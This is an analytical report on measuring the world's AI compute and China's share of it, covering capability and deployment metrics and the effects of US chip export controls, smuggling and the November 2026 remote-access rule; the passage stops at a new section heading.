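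In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, 7.5% above his figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15% below his.

Other companies disclose less. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom, so Epoch AI must estimate what Google pays Broadcom and what each chip costs. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, and in its data notes it describes the resulting error ranges as "relatively unprincipled". It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of these estimates, most 90% confidence intervals run from about two thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

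Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on the peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) each can do per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a plain count of chips can mislead. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second quarter, but their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Those shipments equaled about a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

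### The world total and its growth

Estimates of that stock range from 17.1 million H100-equivalents (Stanford HAI) to 21.3 million (Cuofano, 2026, *The State of AI Compute*), the latter up from roughly 2.5 million in the first quarter of 2024. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things, since about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold but only about 16 million were running. Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, though installing them can take months, and it doesn't subtract retired ones.

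Most of the published figures also come from one source, Epoch AI. Stanford HAI reports the same growth rate and Nvidia share (over 60%) as Epoch AI, and the Federal Reserve (2026) draws its charts of AI clusters from Epoch AI's data. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the figures are right.

Analysts know the growth rate of AI compute better than the total, because a method that always misses the same fraction of chips still gives the right rate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's January data, puts growth in total capacity since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure is for new capacity sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

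When the growth of sales slows, the growth of the stock slows too, but later. Suppose a stock of 20 million has just tripled in a year, so that 13.3 million of it is new. If sales then stay at 13.3 million a year, their growth has stopped, but the stock still grows by two thirds in the following year. The stock's yearly growth fell from an average of 3.3-fold to 2.6-fold in the latest year, which fits this pattern. If it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the stock would reach roughly 44 to 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, but this is an extrapolation.

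A one-off fall of 14% would be hard to see in a total that analysts know only to within about 25%. A lasting change in growth is easier to detect. If growth fell from 3.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year, as in the earlier example, the shortfall would be larger than the error by the second or third year.

Showing that a policy had caused the slowdown would be harder. Growth in quarterly sales fell sharply after the 2023 surge, although no government had set out to slow the world total. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. A government that had imposed a limit in early 2026 could easily have credited those signs to its policy.

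### Owners, borders, buildings and users

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing its sales figures among buyers, using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It runs the calculation many times with different assumptions to see how much the answers vary. A significant minority of the world's compute falls into a category called "Other".

Customs records show where chips go, but with large gaps. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that the United States reported importing $40 billion of chips in 2023. Those imports and domestic production together account for only half of the chips the country consumed. When a chip arrives inside a phone or a server, customs generally records the device, not the chip.

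Exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade don't always match either. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. An analyst with only Malaysia's records would have missed more than four fifths of the imports China recorded.

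Satellite images and building permits provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's accounts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Analysts can use it to compare individual projects. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, for example, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But the database doesn't cover more than half of the world's AI compute, and satellite images don't show which chips a building contains.

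Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, but OpenAI has published its electrical capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. To estimate the number of chips from that capacity, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contains the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. On that assumption, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold while its power grew 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A regulator who tracked only electricity would have underestimated the growth in compute by almost half.

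Where a developer discloses nothing comparable, the estimated range is wide. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and its interval for OpenAI, 1.25 million to 2.2 million, lies inside that range. Because these estimates don't establish which company has more compute, regulators who wanted to cap the largest user would first need better data to identify it.

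### China's share

Three measures of China's share of the world's AI compute differ by a factor of three:

| Measure | China's share | What it counts | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Chips sold to Chinese companies, including Huawei's | Smuggled chips, rented foreign capacity |
| Customs records plus domestic production, since 2022 | About 10% | Chips that ended up in China | Shipments missing from the records, rented foreign capacity |
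| Dataset of AI supercomputers, 2025 | 15% | Large clusters that researchers could identify | Clusters without public evidence, rented foreign capacity |

Smuggling could explain most of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the world had 20 million and Chinese companies legally owned 1 million of them, adding the median would raise China's share from 5% to about 8%. The low estimate would raise it to 6.5% and the high one to 13%. Direct records can't narrow this range much. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, counted only diverted chips that appeared by name in six months of records, and expects the true number to be higher.

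The 10% figure should include some of the smuggled chips, because Chinese customs may record a server that the exporting country did not. But the figure covers several years of purchases, and the ownership estimate suggests that China's share was falling over that time.

The highest figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese part of Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound, because it includes only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. This makes it tempting to conclude that China's true share must be above 15%. But the dataset is also missing many clusters elsewhere, and a share depends on both. Suppose China really has 8% of the world's compute, and researchers can identify 20% of what it has but only 10% of everyone else's. China's share of the dataset would then be:

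(0.08 × 0.20) / (0.08 × 0.20 + 0.92 × 0.10) = 14.8%

The coverage rates in this example are invented, but they show that a dataset can undercount China's compute and still overstate its share.

None of the three measures includes chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, although the World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders". If a developer in Shanghai rents an American company's data centre in Malaysia, the chips count as American in the ownership figure and Malaysian in the customs figure. Measuring how much compute Chinese developers can use would require estimates for each developer, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) initially covers only American companies.

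The customs-based share is the closest measure for a policy meant to keep chips out of China, though it is least reliable where smugglers are most active. A policy meant to limit what Chinese developers can train needs the missing figure for how much computing power those developers use. Under either policy, officials could easily mistake a change of method for a real change. If they quoted 5% from one method one year and 10% from another the next, China's share would seem to have doubled even if it had acquired no chips. Following one measure over time avoids that mistake, provided that smuggling and renting don't grow faster than the number of chips it counts.

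### Why rated speed misleads for running models

All these shares depend on H100-equivalents, which measure how many calculations a chip can do. That is a reasonable guide for training but a poor one for inference, when the chip's arithmetic units are often idle until data arrives from memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each token. Users served together can share each reading of the weights, but the chip must also read each user's own conversation.

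Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, but more and faster memory. The two chips do the same number of calculations per second, so they count equally in H100-equivalents. Yet *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 can produce up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 with one widely used model.

The difference matters more for agents, because each step of a long task adds to the text that the model must keep available. One test in SemiAnalysis's *GLM 5.3 B300 vs H200* replays real coding-agent sessions. Most of each request comes from a cache of stored results, so performance also depends on how much the cache can hold and how fast data moves between machines.

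To allow for this, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The earlier finding that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew only 2.6-fold, comes from this index. The average H100-equivalent in the world's stock could therefore run about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. A limit written in H100-equivalents would not count that growth, which is several times larger than the effect of cutting American compute by a quarter. An inference index is not neutral either, because its value depends on which workloads its designers assume.

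The choice of unit also affects China's share. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 963,000 Nvidia H20 chips sold in 2024, which count as only 144,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules by cutting its arithmetic speed much more than its memory. Under a measure based on memory, the same chips would count as several times as many H100-equivalents.

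### Frontier capability

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers construct one from test results. No single test is enough, because the best models get nearly everything right on old tests and older models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, so it can compare frontier models with models that used 100,000 times less training compute (Epoch AI, 2025).

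The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between capability scores are meaningful.

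OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so Astra's overall lead equals about seven weeks of progress and Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering equals about eleven. A different selection of benchmarks could reverse the overall order.

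METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It records how long skilled people take on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

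This method loses precision when a model can do nearly all the available tasks. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model with horizon h succeeds on a task of length t with probability 1/(1 + t/h), and that the hardest part of the test is 20 tasks of 16 hours each:

| Time horizon | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 10 |
| 32 hours | 13.3 |
| 64 hours | 16 |
| 128 hours | 17.8 |
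| 256 hours | 18.8 |

Raising the estimated time horizon from 16 to 32 hours takes more than three additional successes, but raising it from 128 to 256 hours takes only one, so a single lucky success or faulty task can double the estimate. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and the best models had by then reached that range. The way the curve is fitted also affects the estimates. In March 2026, a correction to METR's statistical model lowered the horizons of some recent systems by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals a little over a month of progress.

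The ECI has the same weakness whenever its hardest benchmarks are nearly solved, although researchers can add new ones. Neither measure includes models that outsiders can't test. If a company stopped releasing models while its internal systems kept improving, both measures would show a pause.

A year-long halt across the whole frontier would leave the ECI about 14 points lower than it would otherwise have been, while a halt of two or three weeks would make a difference of less than one point. These measures can therefore show whether a long pause worked, as long as developers let outsiders test their internal models, but they can't confirm a short one.

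### Capability in use

The most familiar measure of deployment is the number of users, which Epoch AI puts at around one billion for OpenAI. But someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who runs agents all day. Usage can also grow very fast while the number of users stays the same. Epoch AI reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

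Surveys of firms have a similar problem. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function, while their use of agents was still at an early stage. The 88% figure can rise little further, however much more work firms give to AI. It also might hardly change if a chip shortage halved the amount of AI work that firms did.

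Counting tokens served comes closer to measuring work, but tokens are not equivalent. A model that reasons at length produces many more tokens than one that answers directly, sometimes with the same result. An agent may resend the same long document at every step, and a provider that counts all those tokens will report a large increase in traffic that is mostly cached text. Comparing the supply of compute with demand avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts shortages soon if current trends continue, especially for agents, and says everyday users would move to cheaper, smaller models. User numbers could then stay the same while the capability most people use fell behind the frontier.

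A better approach might be to look for traces of AI in finished work. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These figures depend on candid disclosure, and some of the rise may come from new disclosure habits, but a sixfold increase in four months is too large for those habits alone to explain. Stanford HAI reports that the estimated value of generative AI to American consumers rose from $112 billion to $172 billion a year by early 2026, although most of the tools cost little or nothing.

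These measures would be enough to see whether a subsidy had brought AI to many people who had none before. They are much too coarse for a policy meant to slow deployment by 10 or 20%, because growth in a single year ranges from a few per cent to several hundred per cent, depending on the measure.

### Models that cross borders

Downloads are the obvious measure for open-weight models. Hosting sites count requests for a model's files, but these counts don't reliably measure use. A company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, or have an automated system that fetches the same files every night. People also pass on copies and publish modified versions under new names. A developer in Vietnam may download a model through a rented server in Virginia. When researchers have no data on countries, they have to guess, as Jin and colleagues did when they assigned copies of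 code to China or the United States by the hour of the day.

API traffic gives better evidence of actual use, because providers charge for it. A developer knows its customers' accounts and billing addresses, but not who is behind a reseller. Some traffic also bypasses the developer. Epoch AI notes that the large cloud companies offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, alongside open-weight models. Each company has records of only part of the traffic, and few publish them. To get a national total, a government would have to collect records from all of these companies, and it would still lack those of foreign providers.

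Theft may leave no trace that the victim notices. Distillation does leave a trace, because it requires a great many requests to the model, but these can look like an ordinary large customer's, particularly if the sender spreads them over many accounts.

How much these errors matter depends on the aim. If a government wants fewer foreign companies to rely on an API, traffic records from a few providers could show a change of 20 or 30%. If it wants to keep a model's weights inside the country, it needs to know whether any copy has left, more than how many, because one copy abroad is enough to make others. It also needs to know how soon it would find out. Everyone knows the same day if a developer publishes the weights, but the first public sign of a theft may be a model that appears months later and performs suspiciously like the original.

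## Whether export controls and investment change how much compute exists and who has it

The world's AI compute has grown about threefold a year since the United States began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, while China's share of it has fallen. The controls may have moved chips between countries without reducing their number, or they may have slowed growth a little while a boom in spending hid the effect. These trends alone can't show which happened.

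### How the controls developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A year later BIS added a limit on performance density, the processing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers couldn't get round the rules by using more small chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) notes that BIS also began to require licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China.

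In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and added 140 names to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and capped exports to many countries, but BIS never enforced it.

Since then the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales to China of the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee, and a month later BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Trade talks also affected the rules. In late October 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott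 Bessent announced a one-year suspension of a rule covering companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Braumiller Law Group's *(BIS) Plans To Halt Enforcement Of The Recently Issued "Affiliates Rule"* reports that China agreed in return to postpone its own controls on rare earths.

None of these measures limited how many chips American companies could buy for use at home. Most of them concern who may buy chips, though the rules on memory and chipmaking equipment also affect how many China can make.

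### Where a denied chip goes

While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another buyer. Leakage should then be close to 100% for several quarters at a time, because Nvidia orders wafers and memory long before it sells a chip and can't quickly change its output.

American officials seem to see the market the same way. Under the H200 licensing conditions in the Federal Register, sales to China must not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users, and China may receive no more than half as many of a given product as American customers do. Officials would have little reason to impose these conditions if they thought Nvidia could just make more chips.

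The H20 is a partial exception, because the rules led Nvidia to build a slower chip. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s. At the conversion rate given earlier, China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s at about $12,000 each. If Nvidia could have used the same factory capacity to make 1.5 million H100s, the world would have had about 1.25 million more H100-equivalents, or about 6% of its stock at the end of 2025. The world probably lost little or no capacity for running models, because Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but not its memory.

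The mechanism also depends on chips being scarce. If demand fell below supply, chips that couldn't be sold to China would go unsold, and sellers would soon order fewer from TSMC. Controls would then reduce total compute, though it would probably be growing slowly anyway.

### What sets the total

If buyers are competing for a fixed output of chips, total compute depends on what limits that output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up 31% from 4.5 million in 2025. Those chips would provide as much compute as 23 million H100s, more than all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. Each is equivalent to almost four H100s on average, so better designs matter at least as much as the number of chips.

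Buyers would also have to pay about $240 billion for 5.9 million chips at roughly $40,000 each, the price of Nvidia's B300, before any spending on buildings, networks or power. The five largest American owners hold 71% of world compute, and if they bought chips in that proportion, they would pay about $170 billion of the total. Their spending plans influence whether TSMC and the memory companies build new factories. If all five spent less for several years, the world's total compute would fall below its current trend.

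In the short run, the supply of memory limits how many AI chips can be made, however much companies spend. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, yet Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because memory is scarce and expensive. Memory companies can make more HBM by making less ordinary memory for phones and computers. That shift largely explains why the price of ordinary memory rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). AI compute can therefore grow by diverting memory production from other electronics, but only as fast as companies can convert their production lines.

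Electricity limits the number of chips in use more directly than the number in existence. At about 1,000 watts each, 5.9 million chips would draw nearly 6 gigawatts at full load, before cooling. A company that lacks power for its chips has to leave them idle, and a lasting shortage would eventually reduce its orders. A local shortage matters less, because the company can build elsewhere. Texas's pause on grid approvals in August 2026 could change where data centres go, but it would lower the world total only if other places couldn't take the projects or many of them also paused approvals. Epoch AI made a similar judgement about a larger shock in April 2026, when it wrote that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion but probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute.

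The effect of a subsidy depends on what the government pays for. While chips are scarce, a subsidised national data centre gets chips that another buyer would have had. A subsidised memory factory adds to the world's total compute once it is running, which may take years. China's support for its own chipmakers adds to the total in the same way, whatever its purpose.

The total amount of compute therefore depends mainly on decisions by the chip and memory makers and their largest customers, none of whom is trying to set it. This fits the view that competition leaves no one in charge. It also fits part of the supply-chain view, because a government that could restrict the output of TSMC, or of all three big memory companies, would have an influence over the total that export licences don't provide.

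### China as a buyer

China's government has also restricted American chips, limiting H20 imports after the US lifted its own H20 restrictions in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a general policy of discouraging purchases of American chips to help Chinese producers, with official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese authorities reportedly often ignore black-market imports.

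Something similar happened with the H200. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought American permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. No H200s had arrived by May. In July a Commerce official said shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported in November that Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese". The fee and the strict licence conditions may also have put buyers off.

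Applications for 3.4 million chips make a shortage of orders seem unlikely. But sellers may have applied for more chips than their customers would have bought, and Beijing could have blocked purchases that Chinese companies wanted. The applications are therefore a poor guide to how many chips China would have bought from willing sellers.

The Trump administration had argued that selling chips to China would discourage Huawei and others from catching up. Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), called the idea that this would keep China dependent "a delusion". Events so far favour Baker, since Beijing protected its chipmakers even when it could have had better foreign chips. Beijing therefore shares responsibility with American policy for the shortage that supporters of the controls credit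 to them, and for the effort to find substitutes that critics blame on them. Waltz's idea of self-help better explains why Beijing accepted less compute now to reduce its later dependence on a rival.

### Two estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, both as they left legitimate supply chains and as they reached users in China.

For diversion, it listed indictments and press investigations that together allege about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia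 counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Epoch AI reduced the alleged total to allow for false accusations and for chips that never reached China. It then raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of it, with a range from 10% to 80%. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

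To estimate smuggling from resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by their yearly sales. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales range from about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. Because some users arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

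Combining the two estimates gives the median of 660,000 and the interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million quoted earlier. The median is closer to the resale figure, even though the diversion estimate has more weight, because both estimates have long upper tails and an average of two random draws often includes a very high one. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods use some of the same cases and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

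The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are roughly a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's. China legally bought or made about 1.2 million more. At the low end of the interval, smuggling supplied about a fifth of China's compute, and at the high end more than half.

Later evidence suggests how the chips travel but doesn't narrow the range much. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server company, confirmed it had legally shipped a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, under an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. Such a rack has the computing power of about 246 H100s, so about 2,700 racks would equal Epoch AI's median.

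The $3.2 billion gap in Malaysia's trade records over two years would correspond to around 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. That is a little over a quarter of the median, and it excludes anything that Chinese customs also failed to record. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting these chips since 2025. The Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million in October 2026. That is less than half a per cent of the trade gap.

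The Information, a technology news site, alleges a much larger transfer, in which a network linked to Megaspeed moved around 240,000 chips to China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify this. If it is true and the 240,000 include the Megaspeed chips already on Epoch AI's list, the alleged total would rise to about 410,000, still below the median estimate.

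These findings support the critics' claim that buyers evade controls on finished chips. They also partly support the controls' defenders. Smuggled chips sell in China for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so evasion has eased the shortage without ending it, though part of that premium compensates smugglers for their risk. Black-market demand seemed to fall when the US government lifted the H20 restrictions, which suggests that some of the smugglers' customers would have bought legally if they could.

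### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

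ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two analysts reached nearly the same number independently, one by counting the chips China could have obtained and the other by working back from what its models need. They claim to be right only within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, about 700,000 H100-equivalents, is about a quarter of that total.

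On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access, which was due to take effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The TPP of a chip is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100, with speed in trillions of operations a second:

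TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

A data centre crosses the threshold when it provides those companies with 758 H100s (12,000,000/15,832, rounded up). It takes only 334 of the newer B200s, or four racks like the one in Shanghai. At the speed reported for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, repeating that run on 758 chips would take about five months. Smaller projects can therefore stay below the threshold, but the clusters that frontier developers use exceed it.

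Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that digitally linked data centres count together and that those already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew a licence was needed. Chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops, is exempt if the companies report it.

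The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries where advanced chips need a licence whoever the buyer is. American companies building there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company might also get around it by dividing its work among several unconnected data centres, which is easier for running models than for training them. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences officials grant.

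Even strict enforcement would hardly change the world's total compute. If 700,000 rented H100-equivalents all stood idle after losing their Chinese users, the compute in use would fall by 3.5% of a world stock of 20 million. If other customers rented 90% of them, it would fall by 0.35%. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to four of the five countries. If buyers elsewhere take those servers within a few months, the controls are again moving compute, but they are reducing the total if Nvidia's output falls by as much as its sales to those countries.

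### The dispute behind the rule

The rule followed a public dispute within the US government over Megaspeed. The Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Bessent complained the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted the company on an export control list for months. Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, had not acted. "Commerce has the pen," Bessent said. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

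Lutnick feared that a listing would worsen trade tensions with China, according to people familiar with the discussions, cited in an Axios account in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Commerce denied a reported confrontation between Lutnick and Bessent. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. When BIS released the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Bessent later played down the disagreement.

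Farrell and Newman argued that a state can exploit a chokepoint only if its institutions can act. The United States had the legal power to blacklist Megaspeed, and four of its agencies reportedly wanted to, but one department could delay the decision. Anyone who holds the supply-chain view has to allow for such delays, even where American jurisdiction is clear.

### Huawei with and without foreign memory

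China's other source of compute is its own industry, which Huawei leads. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Its median estimate divides them by the memory they use:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before the December 2024 controls | 430,000 |
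| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled more recently | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and the stockpile of that memory should run out during 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it could make around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. That much HBM would be worth over $40 billion, an implausible amount to smuggle.

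These forecasts compare chips by arithmetic speed. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. The forecasts also leave out the lower-bandwidth memory that Huawei uses in half of its 2026 chips, though its published plans don't rely on that memory in later years. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

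This is the strongest evidence on controls for the supply-chain view. Controls on memory and lithography seem to hold Huawei back more reliably than controls on finished chips hold back Chinese buyers. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei's lag is a reason to keep the controls. But Chinese firms obtained more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million chips, before the 2024 rules came into force, so those rules took about two years to have their full effect. Chinese developers are also still trying to switch to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on them for one model, even with help from Huawei's engineers, but Singh reports that it plans to use them for another in 2027.

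Withholding memory from Huawei may increase the world's total computing power. In 2026 Nvidia's chips have about 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. If memory makers sell Nvidia what Huawei can't buy, the memory for 100,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips could support up to 270,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips, provided that TSMC could make the extra processors. Total memory bandwidth, however, would not increase.

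### What would have happened without the controls

The controls' effect on total compute depends on how many more chips China would have bought without them and how much manufacturers would have expanded production in response. Nobody has published good estimates of either. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose China would have bought 3 million more H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If manufacturers would have made no extra chips, the controls moved all 3 million to other buyers and left the total unchanged. If manufacturers would have made one extra chip for every four of these additional sales, the controls reduced the total by 750,000, a little under 4% of the world's stock.

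China's own production makes the comparison harder. With free access to foreign equipment, memory and foundries, Chinese companies could have made many more AI chips. A factory that China couldn't build for lack of tools isn't necessarily built elsewhere, so the controls may have lowered the world's total compute in this way. But without the controls, Chinese developers could have bought any Nvidia chip and would have had less reason to buy Huawei's, and the government might have spent less on building a domestic chip industry. The net effect could be in either direction.

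Estimating the effect of the American controls also requires an assumption about what Beijing would have done without them. If China's leaders wanted self-reliance mainly because of the controls, they would otherwise have let companies buy chips freely, and the extra purchases could have been very large. If they would have limited imports anyway, as they did with the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again, American policy accounts for less of China's shortage than the licence figures suggest.

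## Whether anyone can hold back or speed up capability

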